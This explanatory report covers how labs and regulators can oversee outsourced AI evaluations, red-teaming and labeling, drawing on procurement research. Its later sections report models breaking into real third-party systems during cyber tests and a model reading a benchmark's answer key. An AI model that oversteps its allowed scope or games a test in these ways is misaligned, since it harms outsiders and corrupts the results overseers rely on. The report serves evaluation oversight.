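# In-House Expertise for Overseeing Outsourced AI Evaluations, Red-Teaming and Data Labeling

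## What labs and regulators outsource, and what overseeing it involves

Companies that build large AI models get part of their safety testing and much of their human-made training data from outside organizations. They use nonprofits and specialist firms to measure what a model can do, recruit outsiders to look for ways to make it fail, and pay contractors by the hour to write and grade the examples it learns from. Public bodies that oversee these companies also rely on outside testers. Here, the *buyer* is the lab or public body that commissions the work and relies on the result, and the *vendor* is whoever does the work, paid or unpaid.

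A lab or regulator that outsources this work still needs to understand it. Its own staff need enough technical skill to tell the vendor what to do, notice when the result is poor and get it corrected. The difficulty is knowing how much skill that takes.

### What changes hands

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The nonprofit METR runs one of the best known. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), people first complete a large set of tasks, and METR scores each task's difficulty by how long they took. Models then attempt the same tasks, and the result is a "time horizon," the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish. This number depends on many choices, such as which tasks to include and how to time the humans. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),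 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's latest results in November and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for ways to make a model or its safeguards fail. To test GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They attacked successive versions of the model from early March to late June, using an internal tool for the first three phases and the iPhone app, as a customer would, for the fourth.

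*Data labeling* once meant tagging pictures and text, but it now covers any human work that produces or judges training and test data. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language account of people who do this work, describes a project at the vendor Mercor. Several hundred workers wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. One task took hours, and reviewers then checked the work. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told the worker at the center of the story what the data was for.

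Most of the visible money is in labeling. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its rivals include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI. China has its own vendors, such as UniPat, but The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also wants Chinese model developers as clients.

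The market for safety evaluations is much smaller. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) counted only a handful of specialized private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, along with a few government agencies. Firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well safeguards work. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as outside testers of its o3 model. OpenAI has since announced that assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

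Some public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test labs' models before release. Others depend on tests they did not design. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the European Union's AI Office as an example of a body that has run such tests. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build and keep enough expertise to do the auditing themselves, and they favor private auditors under public supervision. Some legislative proposals would have the state license private verifiers.

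### Why buyers go outside

Labs often outsource because they have more work than their own staff can do. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, praised the labs' internal teams but thought the job was too big for them, because general-purpose systems reach about a billion people in dozens of languages, and the internal team probably has no fluent speaker of some of those languages. Routine work can also be too much for internal staff, as when a lab needs ten thousand graded answers by next month.

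Other buyers outsource because they need a skill too rarely to hire someone for it. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys. The rate is high, but a lab that needs forty hours of a civil rights lawyer's judgment pays $16,000 and doesn't have to keep a lawyer on the payroll.

Labs also hire outside assessors for their independence, because someone with no stake in a launch can say things an employee might not. OpenAI says that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation". Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer is trying both to ship quickly and to judge whether shipping is safe, and that the push for speed puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early.

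How closely a buyer should direct outsourced work depends on why it is buying it. A lab can dictate every detail of a labeling job, which usually improves the work, but dictating an independent assessment in the same way would remove the independence the lab wanted. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgment about method and interpretation, and report without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own metrics and criteria, and give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors. The lab can therefore pose a question, set security rules and point out factual errors, but the assessor decides the method and conclusions.

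In practice, a contract can divide control between the lab and the assessor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce takes no fee and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI approves the individual staff, decides on each request for more access, may ask for redactions of non-public information, and bars publication of results about internal-only models. OpenAI therefore controls most of what the report can cover. Adan and colleagues distinguish these kinds of control as *design authority* (deciding what to test and how) and *infrastructure authority* (controlling the models, computing power, data and money). In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, design authority alone never gave more than partial independence.

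By that standard the OpenAI pilots are partial too, and critics have objected. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts them with the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. The assessors' main defense is disclosure. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's similar right to explain the limits of its work in public. OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they are published, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists among its principles for assessors.

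The lab still needs skilled staff. Because it cannot take over a weak independent assessment halfway through, it has to choose the assessor well and read the result closely. Its options for correcting the work are more limited than with a labeling vendor. It can supply missing access, show that a fact is wrong, repeat part of the work, publish a disagreement or commission someone else. An engineer who can spot a real flaw in a test can also invent a technical-sounding objection to an unwelcome finding, so there is good reason to put such objections in writing where a third party can see them.

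### The buyer's five tasks

Whatever service it buys, a lab or regulator has to specify the work, select and supervise a vendor, accept or reject the delivered work, and use what it accepts.

**Specify.** A buyer with no technical staff can name a worry, such as that the model might help hackers, but can't turn it into a test. Somebody has to decide which version of the model to test, with which tools, with safeguards on or off, and what result would change a decision. The test design also has to cover the software around the model, which OpenAI calls the *harness*. OpenAI notes that this software can change how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Timing matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught recent incidents, such as the one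 involving the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The buyer can't yet leave the design to an AI model either. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

Without someone who can assess vendors' past work, a buyer has to choose among them by price, reputation and résumés. Labeling companies know this and advertise their experts' credentials heavily, but credentials are weak evidence. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a survey of the Chinese and American data trade, relays reports that vendors have used experts' names to vouch for machine-generated data. Buyers may also have few vendors to choose from. In March 2026, hackers took an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor, including records of how Anthropic labels safety data. Mercor's founder later claimed that every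 frontier lab had expanded its business with the company since the breach. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, wondered whether that showed loyalty or a lack of alternatives. Meta, at least, had suspended its work with Mercor.

Buyers need to supervise projects while they are under way, because problems arise then and some are the buyer's fault. Brundage and colleagues list problems that outside evaluators run into: bugs that appear only after hours of testing, limits on the number of queries, providers that switch to a weaker version of the model when their servers are busy, and updates partway through that invalidate all the earlier work. An engineer assigned by the lab can see when the model has changed, which the vendor often cannot. In labeling, supervision means answering questions about the instructions. Workers who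 do not know who the client is or what the data is for cannot settle an unclear case by considering its purpose, so they will guess, and hundreds of people will guess differently.

**Accept.** The buyer decides whether the work meets the specification. A buyer without technical staff can check that the right number of test runs or labels arrived on time, but not whether they are correct. According to 硅星人Pro, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding ability, after an audit of 138 of its problems found substantive faults in 59.4% of them. Only people able to solve the problems themselves could have found those faults. Some developers now check purchased data by *ablation*, which means comparing models trained with and without it, and have blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be very poor. The method is sound, but it takes researchers and computing power that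 few regulators have.

A finding has to lead to a decision, such as delaying the release, adding a safeguard, retraining the model or accepting the problem. Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that the British and American institutes found before release and that developers then fixed. A buyer that cannot reproduce a reported failure cannot tell whether its fix worked. It may also keep relying on a report after the model has changed, and Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

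### Why the work is hard to judge after delivery

Unlike most bad purchases, a bad evaluation may give the buyer no sign of trouble, because a clean result can come from a safe model or a weak test.

How much a buyer should be reassured when a red team finds nothing depends on how good the search was, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a lab puts the chance that its model has a serious flaw at 30%. A strong red team would find such a flaw 90% of the time and a weak team 20% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. If the strong team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7), or about 4%. If the weak team finds nothing, it falls only to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26%. The two reports may be worded identically, so the buyer has to know how red teams search to estimate how good each search was. A report that does contain failures has a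 related limit, because the worst behavior an evaluation finds is, as Brundage and colleagues point out, only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

Labels have the same defect on a smaller scale. On another Mercor job that 凤凰网 describes, workers rated a chatbot's conversations for tone and for how well it followed instructions. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing English. A careless "4 out of 5" looks identical to a careful one, so finding it requires someone who knows what good tone is to reread the conversation. Code is easier to check because a computer can run it to test whether it works. No such check exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, which is why labs pay people to write rules for grading them. Labs therefore cannot automatically check most of the human judgment they buy.

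Economists call purchases like this *credence goods*, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973 for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use without paying for further information. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner of a car that runs again still does not know whether it needed the new part. Darby and Karni added the term to the existing categories of *search goods*, such as chairs, which buyers can judge before paying, and *experience goods*, such as restaurant meals, which buyers can judge after consuming them.

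Evaluations and labels fit the description well, but the problem is worse because vendors may not know their own work is flawed. The mechanic in the textbook case knows the truth and may lie about it. An honest evaluator may not know that its test was too weak to find anything, and a conscientious labeler can repeatedly misread an instruction. Penalties for cheating and concern for reputation do little against errors that the vendor has not noticed.

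Whether something is a credence good also depends on the buyer. A retired mechanic can check a garage's work by looking under the hood. Similarly, a lab with one engineer who can read test transcripts (the full records of what a model did) can tell whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because a tool crashed. Each skill the buyer keeps in-house lets it inspect some part of the work, but requires paying a salary.

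The question is how little in-house skill a buyer can have and still detect and correct bad work. It needs to be able to do both, because a buyer may sense that a batch of labels is bad but be unable to write the instruction that would fix it. The question is about the minimum because a buyer with enough skilled staff to redo everything would need a vendor only for independence, which it cannot supply for itself.

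## What research on firms and public purchasing says about buyers who lack expertise

Long before AI labs existed, manufacturers and governments were buying technical work they could not easily judge. Management scholars have studied why some of these buyers keep experts in things they no longer make, and economists have used purchasing records to estimate how much weak buyers cost. How much a lab or regulator can learn from this research depends on how closely buying an AI evaluation resembles buying an engine part or a mile of road.

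### Why it takes research to use research

In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), Cohen and Levinthal argued that doing research gives a firm new knowledge and also makes it better at using what others have found out. Economists had previously considered only the first effect. Cohen and Levinthal developed the idea in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), which defines the term as an organization's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the organization already knows. Prior knowledge helps individuals learn too. In an experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

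The core of their model fits on one line:

z = M + γ(θR + T)

Here z is the technical knowledge a firm gains, M is its own research, R is its competitors' research, θ is the share of competitors' research that leaks out, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. The firm's absorptive capacity, γ, is the fraction of this outside knowledge it can use. It rises with the firm's own research and falls when the subject is hard to learn. The firm's own research therefore adds to its knowledge both directly, through what it discovers, and indirectly, by raising γ.

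As an invented example, suppose the outside knowledge, θR + T, comes to 100 units. One firm does 10 units of its own research and can use 40% of the outside knowledge, for a total of 10 + 40 = 50. Another does 1 unit and can use 2%, for a total of 1 + 2 = 3. If the outside knowledge doubles, the first firm's total rises to 90 and the second's to 5. A firm that can use none of it (γ = 0) has only what it works out for itself, however much others publish or sell to it.

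Now suppose the weaker firm doubles its own research to 2 units, and this raises γ from 2% to 6%. With 100 units of outside research, its total rises from 3 to 8, a gain of 5. With 200 units outside, its total rises from 5 to 14, a gain of 9. In-house experts are worth more when there is more outside knowledge for them to use. A manager who outsources a function and then lets its experts go is assuming the opposite. A lab that triples its spending on outside evaluations has more reason to employ people who can interpret them.

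However, the model covers knowledge that a firm did not commission, and Cohen and Levinthal thought commissioned knowledge was easier to absorb. Contract research labs and suppliers aim their work at the customer's needs, unlike a university physicist. Cohen and Levinthal's data fit this idea. They combined a survey of research managers with research spending as a share of sales from 1975 to 1977 for 1,719 business units of American manufacturers. Research spending rose most with the importance of knowledge from universities, followed by government labs, materials suppliers and finally equipment suppliers, although not every step in that ranking was statistically significant.

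Cohen and Levinthal expected applied sciences to demand less in-house research than basic ones, and most did, but computer science resembled a basic science. They explained that a firm needs a larger staff to keep up with a field that moves quickly. Commissioned AI work is therefore easy to absorb in that it is applied, but hard in that the field moves quickly. The evidence is indirect. Cohen and Levinthal saw firms spend more on research where learning was harder, and inferred that the spending built absorptive capacity. They did not observe whether those firms made better use of what they learned.

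Their account of how a firm falls behind is more worrying for regulators. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may miss the developments that would give it reason to start again, and catching up costs more the longer it waits. Cohen and Levinthal call this *lockout*, and they note that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to see what that capacity is worth. By the same reasoning, an agency with no evaluators is badly placed to judge whether it needs any. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, make a similar argument about countries, that if absorptive capacity is low enough, an increase in outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to build it.

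Building expertise through hiring takes time because new technical staff must learn how an organization works and what its problems are. Consultants may never learn this. One good hire is also not enough, because a *gatekeeper* who translates outside findings still needs colleagues who can understand the translation. Even a very expert team may dismiss good outside work if all its members share the same specialized language and assumptions, a pattern known as "not invented here." A lab's safety team could therefore be highly skilled and still make poor use of work by an evaluator who thinks differently.

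Skill in one area may also be useless in another. Lane and Lubatkin (1998), in *Relative Absorptive-Capacity and Interorganizational Learning*, objected that Cohen and Levinthal's definition of absorptive capacity implied that a firm could learn equally well from anyone. They defined it instead for a pair of organizations, based on how similar the two are in knowledge, in structure and pay policies, and in their ideas about which problems matter. A lab full of machine-learning engineers can probably follow METR's transcripts closely and still be unable to judge a biosecurity evaluation from SecureBio, and a count of "technical staff" would not reveal that gap. Similarity may matter less than Lane and Lubatkin thought, however, because Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012), in *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, tracked patent citations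 between alliance partners and found that technological similarity increased learning only modestly.

### Firms that know more than they make

Aircraft engine makers buy important parts of their engines' control systems from suppliers, yet they have kept their own knowledge of parts they no longer make. This looks wasteful because they pay for the same expertise twice, in the supplier's price and in their own employees' salaries.

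Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, give two reasons for engine makers to maintain apparently wasteful knowledge of the parts they buy. The technologies in an engine advance at different speeds, so a part that fitted last year's design may hold back this year's. Parts also affect one another in unpredicted ways, and a supplier that knows only its own part can't resolve the resulting problems. The engine maker has to know enough about all the parts to make them work together. The knowledge has to be deep as well as broad. Prencipe (2000), in *Breadth and Depth of Technological Capabilities in CoPS*, found that engine makers needed to understand the inner workings of bought components in order to specify, assess, test and integrate them.

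AI labs have both of these problems. A vendor may build a test for a model that gains new tools a few months later, and the model, the harness and the safeguards can interact in ways their makers didn't foresee. The engine studies describe what established firms in one industry did, so they don't prove that the extra knowledge was necessary. An engine maker that had dropped its experts might have managed without them. But these firms kept paying for the knowledge even though they had strong reasons to cut costs.

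Governments have often let that knowledge go. *Sharing Power* (Kettl, 1993) examined American programs that relied on contractors, including the Superfund cleanup of toxic waste and the Energy Department's production of nuclear weapons. Reformers had hoped that private competition would make such programs efficient, but Kettl found that contracting out tended to make inefficiency worse, because the government seldom bought in truly competitive markets and was a poor judge of the ones it did buy in. He argued that government should become a "smart buyer" that knows what it wants and can judge what it has bought. Nuclear regulators expect much the same of plant operators, under the name *intelligent customer*.

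Experts disagree about what a smart buyer has to know. Kelman, in *Remaking Federal Procurement*, accepts Kettl's point but holds that a buyer "need not know how to produce" what it buys. In his view, it has to set requirements and incentives, choose the right supplier and administer the contract, which take different skills from building a computer or running a school. Prencipe's engine makers needed more than these skills. A regulator could hire good contract managers on Kelman's view, but on Prencipe's it needs evaluators.

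Which of them is right about a given purchase depends on whether the buyer can check the product without understanding how the supplier made it. An office can switch on a computer and see that it works. An evaluation is closer to the engine part, because only someone who knows how test environments are built can tell a weak model from a broken test. A buyer of evaluations therefore needs that knowledge as well as Kelman's skills.

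### What weak buyers cost governments

*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) is the largest study of the question. It analyzed 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies, concentrating on off-the-shelf goods, which are the simplest purchases. In Russia, a school or hospital makes a purchase with a procurement officer, who writes the announcement, sets a maximum price and directs the screening of bidders. Many organizations used several officers and many officers served several organizations, so the economists could see how prices changed when an organization switched officers. They used the text of the contracts to sort purchases into narrow categories, and checked the results on medicines, because boxes of the same drug vary little.

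Prices dropped sharply when an organization moved to a more effective officer. Officers and the organizations they bought for together explained 39% of the variation in prices paid for the same item, in roughly equal shares. (A 2017 draft put the figure at 60%, which suggests that it depends heavily on statistical method.) The economists estimated that bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the 75th percentile would cut spending by about 12%, or $10 billion a year. Buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer delays, overruns and renegotiated contracts, so their low prices did not come from accepting worse service.

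These results show that buyers matter even when the goods are standard, but they don't show that technical knowledge is the reason. The better buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders, which an officer might do through diligence alone. Bad specifications may also be part of the explanation, because ineffective buyers in the economists' model ask for unusual product features that raise suppliers' costs.

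Prices are much less useful for comparing complex services, because no two contracts are alike. In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) instead counted delays, cost overruns and renegotiations in 122,533 American federal contracts for services and construction from 2010 to 2015. Problems were common, and the average contract took 486 days instead of the planned 244. To measure the competence of the 96 bureaus that awarded the contracts, they used an annual survey in which federal employees rate the quality of their own unit's work.

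Comparing good bureaus with bad ones would have given the wrong answer. Employees of NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave their units the highest ratings, yet those agencies had worse delays and overruns than the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice, which had the lowest ratings, probably because NASA's contracts are harder. Decarolis and colleagues therefore needed something that changed a bureau's competence without changing the difficulty of its contracts, and they used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other white-collar staff. A well-run office has routines that survive such a loss, but a badly run one may depend on the person who died.

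With this method, a one-standard-deviation rise in competence cut days of delay by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and the number of renegotiations by about half. If every bureau were as competent as a NASA research center in the top tenth, the government would save $2.6 billion a year in overruns. These effects are about ten times as large as in the simple comparison, and they warrant some caution. A sudden death can delay a contract just by leaving a post vacant, even in a competent office, and the estimate may include some of that disruption.

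Decarolis and colleagues also tried to find out what made a bureau competent. Cooperation among employees seemed to matter more than their individual skills or incentives, though the study's method could not properly separate the three factors. If that holds for AI, a skilled evaluator will be less useful to a lab if they never talk to the people who write the contracts or decide on releases.

Competent contracting staff also need enough time to do their work well. Warren (2014), in *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms*, studied 150,000 federal contracts to see what happens when contracting officers retire and leave their work to colleagues. The busier offices relied less on competition and fixed prices, faced a higher risk of renegotiation and paid more. Giuffrida and Raiteri (2022), in *Workload and R&D procurement*, used unexpected retirements in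 the same way to study research contracts. With the budget and the number of purchases held fixed, one additional officer raised the chance that a contract led to a patent by 2.5 percentage points. Overworked officers seem to have had too little time for the key specifications and so to have given researchers poorer guidance.

Of these studies, the one on research contracts is closest to AI evaluation because the government was buying knowledge. Patents are a crude measure of that knowledge, since a supplier can patent an invention that the buyer is unable to use. Still, the result suggests that a lab can harm an evaluation by giving a capable engineer five vendors to manage at once.

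State highway departments that rely on consultants for expertise they lack tend to pay more for roads. For *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2024), Liscow, Nober and Slattery surveyed transportation departments and road builders in all 50 states and compared the answers with the cost of individual projects. They found that a state whose staff got only a neutral rating had costs per mile almost 30% higher than a state with better-rated staff (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Procurement and infrastructure costs*, 2023). States with the worst staff retention and the heaviest use of consultants paid 20% more per mile, according to Construction Briefing's *Why contractor consolidation and public cutbacks drive up US road build costs*. Frequent changes to work already under way were a large part of the problem, and each change added about $25,000 a mile. The researchers blame poor project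 plans on thin staffing and "consultants with limited institutional knowledge and misaligned incentives."

The survey results are correlations, and difficult roads might lead a state both to hire more consultants and to pay more per mile. Evidence from retirements is less open to this objection. The same economists later studied engineers who retired from California's transportation department. According to a summary of that work in slides presented to the Oregon Legislature in 2026, having such engineers saves six times the cost of their salaries and benefits. The Transit Costs Project at New York University, in its case studies of subway construction, attributes part of the high cost of American subways to agencies with too few staff of their own to manage their consultants.

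### How far the findings apply to AI

A frontier lab resembles the engine maker. It has plenty of experts, pays them well and has to make purchased work fit its own product. A regulator is more like the highway department. Its pay is limited, its technical staff is shrinking or nonexistent, and the consultants it can hire also work for the industry. Estimates from public purchasing are therefore more informative about regulators than about labs. A lab's usual problem is more likely to be Warren's, where the people who could check a vendor's work are busy with something else.

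Three features of the older cases reappear in AI. Quality is hard to see, especially in the research contracts. Plans change during the work, as they do when a developer updates a model halfway through a test, and the buyer needs someone who can renegotiate the contract without being overcharged. Buyers can also become dependent on consultants. A regulator that lets one firm write its test requirements, run the tests and explain the results has no independent way to find out whether the requirements were poor.

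The measurements carry over much less well. An engineer can drill a core from a finished road to find out how thick the asphalt is. Even Decarolis and colleagues, who gave up on price, could measure delays, cost overruns and renegotiations. But a weak AI evaluation can finish on time and on budget with no renegotiation, while a careful evaluator who notices odd behavior in the model will ask for more time and money. An agency that judged its evaluators by delays and overruns would come to favor the weaker ones.

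Price is an equally poor guide to safety. In the earlier example of a model with a 30% chance of a serious flaw, the strong red team leaves a flaw undetected 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.1) and the weak team 24% of the time (0.3 × 0.8). If a flaw that reaches the public costs $10 million to fix, hiring the weak team costs an extra $2.1 million on average. The team's fee doesn't include that loss, and the weak team may well charge less. The 12% and 30% figures from Russia and the American highways therefore don't measure how much a lab would gain from better buyers. The gain could be far larger for evaluations, because the main loss comes from what the buyer fails to find out.

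Knowledge also goes out of date much faster in AI. What a highway engineer learned about drainage twenty years ago is still useful, but an evaluator who last built a test two years ago would be working from experience with much weaker models. Cohen and Levinthal's remark about fast-moving fields applies strongly here. The buyer needs people who keep doing some of the work, because those who only manage contracts will lose the ability to judge it.

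### What can replace the buyer's own knowledge

Many buyers do well enough despite knowing little about what they buy. Most patients survive surgery, for example, even though few can judge a surgeon's technique. Although Kettl (2016) criticized government contracting, he told Congress there was "no doubt" that good contracting for commercially available services can save money. A buyer with few experts can rely partly on vendors' specialization, competition and concern for their reputations.

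Specialization is the best of these arguments. An evaluator that tests models from several labs sees more kinds of failure than any one lab's team, and can spread the cost of a good test over all its clients. If it also delivers results in a form that takes no special knowledge to use, then on Cohen and Levinthal's own model the buyer's research adds nothing to its ability to absorb them. A set of programming problems with working automatic checks comes close to this. The argument fails when the buyer has to combine the specialist's work with something the specialist can't see, such as an unreleased model or a safeguard the lab added last week. It also fails when a result looks simple but takes expertise to interpret. METR's time-horizon chart is easy to read, for example, but a buyer needs to know which tasks METR left out to judge whether the chart bears on a particular release.

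Competition can also help weak buyers a lot, as Best and colleagues found in Russia. For certain goods and parts of the year, the government paid winning bidders who offered foreign-made products only 85% of their bid. The rule lowered prices, although a handicap on foreign goods would be expected to raise them. Prices fell by 12% when the least effective quarter of buyers ran the auctions, and by only 0.7% under the most effective quarter. Weak buyers had been attracting few bidders, and the rule brought in local firms that now thought they could win. A government can therefore make up for some of its buyers' failings by changing the rules, which is often easier than hiring better people.

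But those auctions were for standard goods. When buyers can't see quality, vendors compete on what buyers can see, and more competition may make quality worse. Competition also depends partly on capable buyers. The overloaded offices in Warren's study used it less, and Best and colleagues found that effective officers drew more bidders. In safety evaluation, only two or three firms may be able to do a particular job.

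A buyer could try to make up for its lack of expertise by hiring several vendors for the same work and comparing the results. This can be cheap for labels, but for red-teaming it is a poor substitute for knowing whom to hire. In the same hypothetical case, the chance of a serious flaw is 26% after a clean report from one weak team and about 22% after clean reports from two. It takes clean reports from ten weak teams to get near the 4% that one strong team achieves. These figures assume that the teams work independently and search in different ways. If all ten start from the same published list of attacks, the other nine may add almost nothing to the first.

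Relying on reputation takes less expertise from the individual buyer, who can choose a vendor that others trust. Reputation does seem to influence contracts for technical work. A 2000 study of India's custom software industry by Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo found that contract terms, and the share of overruns each side ended up paying, varied with signs of a firm's reputation. But software clients eventually find out whether the program runs, whereas a missed flaw in an AI model may surface years later, or someone may fix it by accident in the next version, and then nobody connects it with the evaluator. Reputation also depends on some customers being able to recognize bad work and willing to talk about it. Labs that have blacklisted data vendors after testing their products can recognize bad work, but this doesn't help a regulator or a smaller company unless the labs publish what they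 found.

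## Specifying an outside evaluation and verifying its setup

Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv, had a reputation that would reassure a buyer. Its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and investors had valued it at $450 million, according to Robinson (2026). In 2026, models from all three labs reached the internet during Irregular's tests and broke into the systems of real organizations. Neither Irregular nor the labs had intended the models to have internet access, and nobody had properly checked whether they did.

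A good reputation could not prevent this, because the fault was in the setup, which a buyer and its vendor have to agree on for each test.

### What to settle before a run

A specification starts from the decision that the result will inform. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, labs use *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data (the flag) that the tester has hidden there. These exercises measure ability but are a poor test of whether the model respects limits. Anthropic admitted after the incidents that it had never tested a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Choosing the question requires knowing both how attackers work and what result would delay a release. In a large lab, that knowledge may be split between two people, who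 would need to confer.

The buyer also has to specify the exact version of the model to be tested. METR's (2026) summary of its test of Claude Mythos 5.2 gives the date of its observations (September 23), the access it had (the model's programming interface, or API, plus some information from Anthropic) and the snapshot it tested, which another METR report calls "Model 3 Early". Without such a record, nobody can tell later whether the findings apply to the product on sale. An engineer who knows the lab's release system has to confirm that the vendor is connected to the right snapshot.

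"Safeguards off" needs the same precision, because it can mean two things. In the Irregular tests, Anthropic had switched off the classifiers that detect and block misuse, but the models kept their safety training. For other tests, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions without that training. A specification that doesn't say which is meant could produce a result that nobody can interpret. Someone from the team that builds the safeguards should configure them for the test and specify what will contain the model once they are off.

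The tools and budget a model is given limit what behavior a test can reveal. Irregular found that models usually went astray late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, so a test that stopped after fifty would have shown no problem. To set a sensible limit, the buyer needs someone who has run models on similar tasks and seen where they stall.

Scope covers which systems the model may attack and what it may do to them. Companies that hire human hackers to test their defenses write this down as rules of engagement, and a security tester with that background can do the same for a model. Network access is a separate decision, because a written rule does not block a connection. Access can also be partial. Robinson describes a test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in which the testing firm, Frontier Security, blocked most of the web but allowed the code-sharing site GitHub so that the model could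 install software. The model downloaded the benchmark from GitHub and read the answer key, which harmed no outsider but made the score worthless. A network engineer could have listed everything that the exception made reachable.

Stopping rules specify when a run ends and who can end it. The obvious rule is a time limit, but the model may also need a way to abort the task. In one of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. An evaluation engineer can build in a way to abort, and a manager has to give someone the authority to halt a test even when the lab is waiting for the results.

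Somebody then has to monitor the run. A model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so ordinary security software will flag nearly everything it does. The person monitoring therefore has to know the exercise well enough to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

### Rights to the records and the report

Before the work starts, the buyer should secure its right to the complete transcripts and network logs, and settle how long the vendor will keep them and how soon the vendor must report an incident. An engineer has to specify the format, because a summary or a score sheet can't show where a model's traffic went. Robinson found no public reporting of the contract terms between the labs and Irregular, so it is unknown how they divided responsibility. After the incidents, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees with testers on scope, internet access, isolation,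 handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. That list would make a reasonable first draft of a contract schedule.

With an independent assessor, the harder terms concern publication. Anthropic and METR worked under several different arrangements in 2026:

- For a review of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that it redacted nothing.
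- For the Mythos 5.2 test, METR took no fee and drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.
- For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
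- For the METR team that now has employee-like access, announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the company as limiting redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction justified.

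The right to disclose a redaction is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can give the conclusion less weight. The lab needs a researcher to judge which details would help a competitor or an attacker, since a lawyer working alone will probably cut too much.

### How tests at Irregular reached real systems

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic stated in its prompts that Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* agrees that the access was unintentional. Neither account explains which company was responsible for closing the connection.

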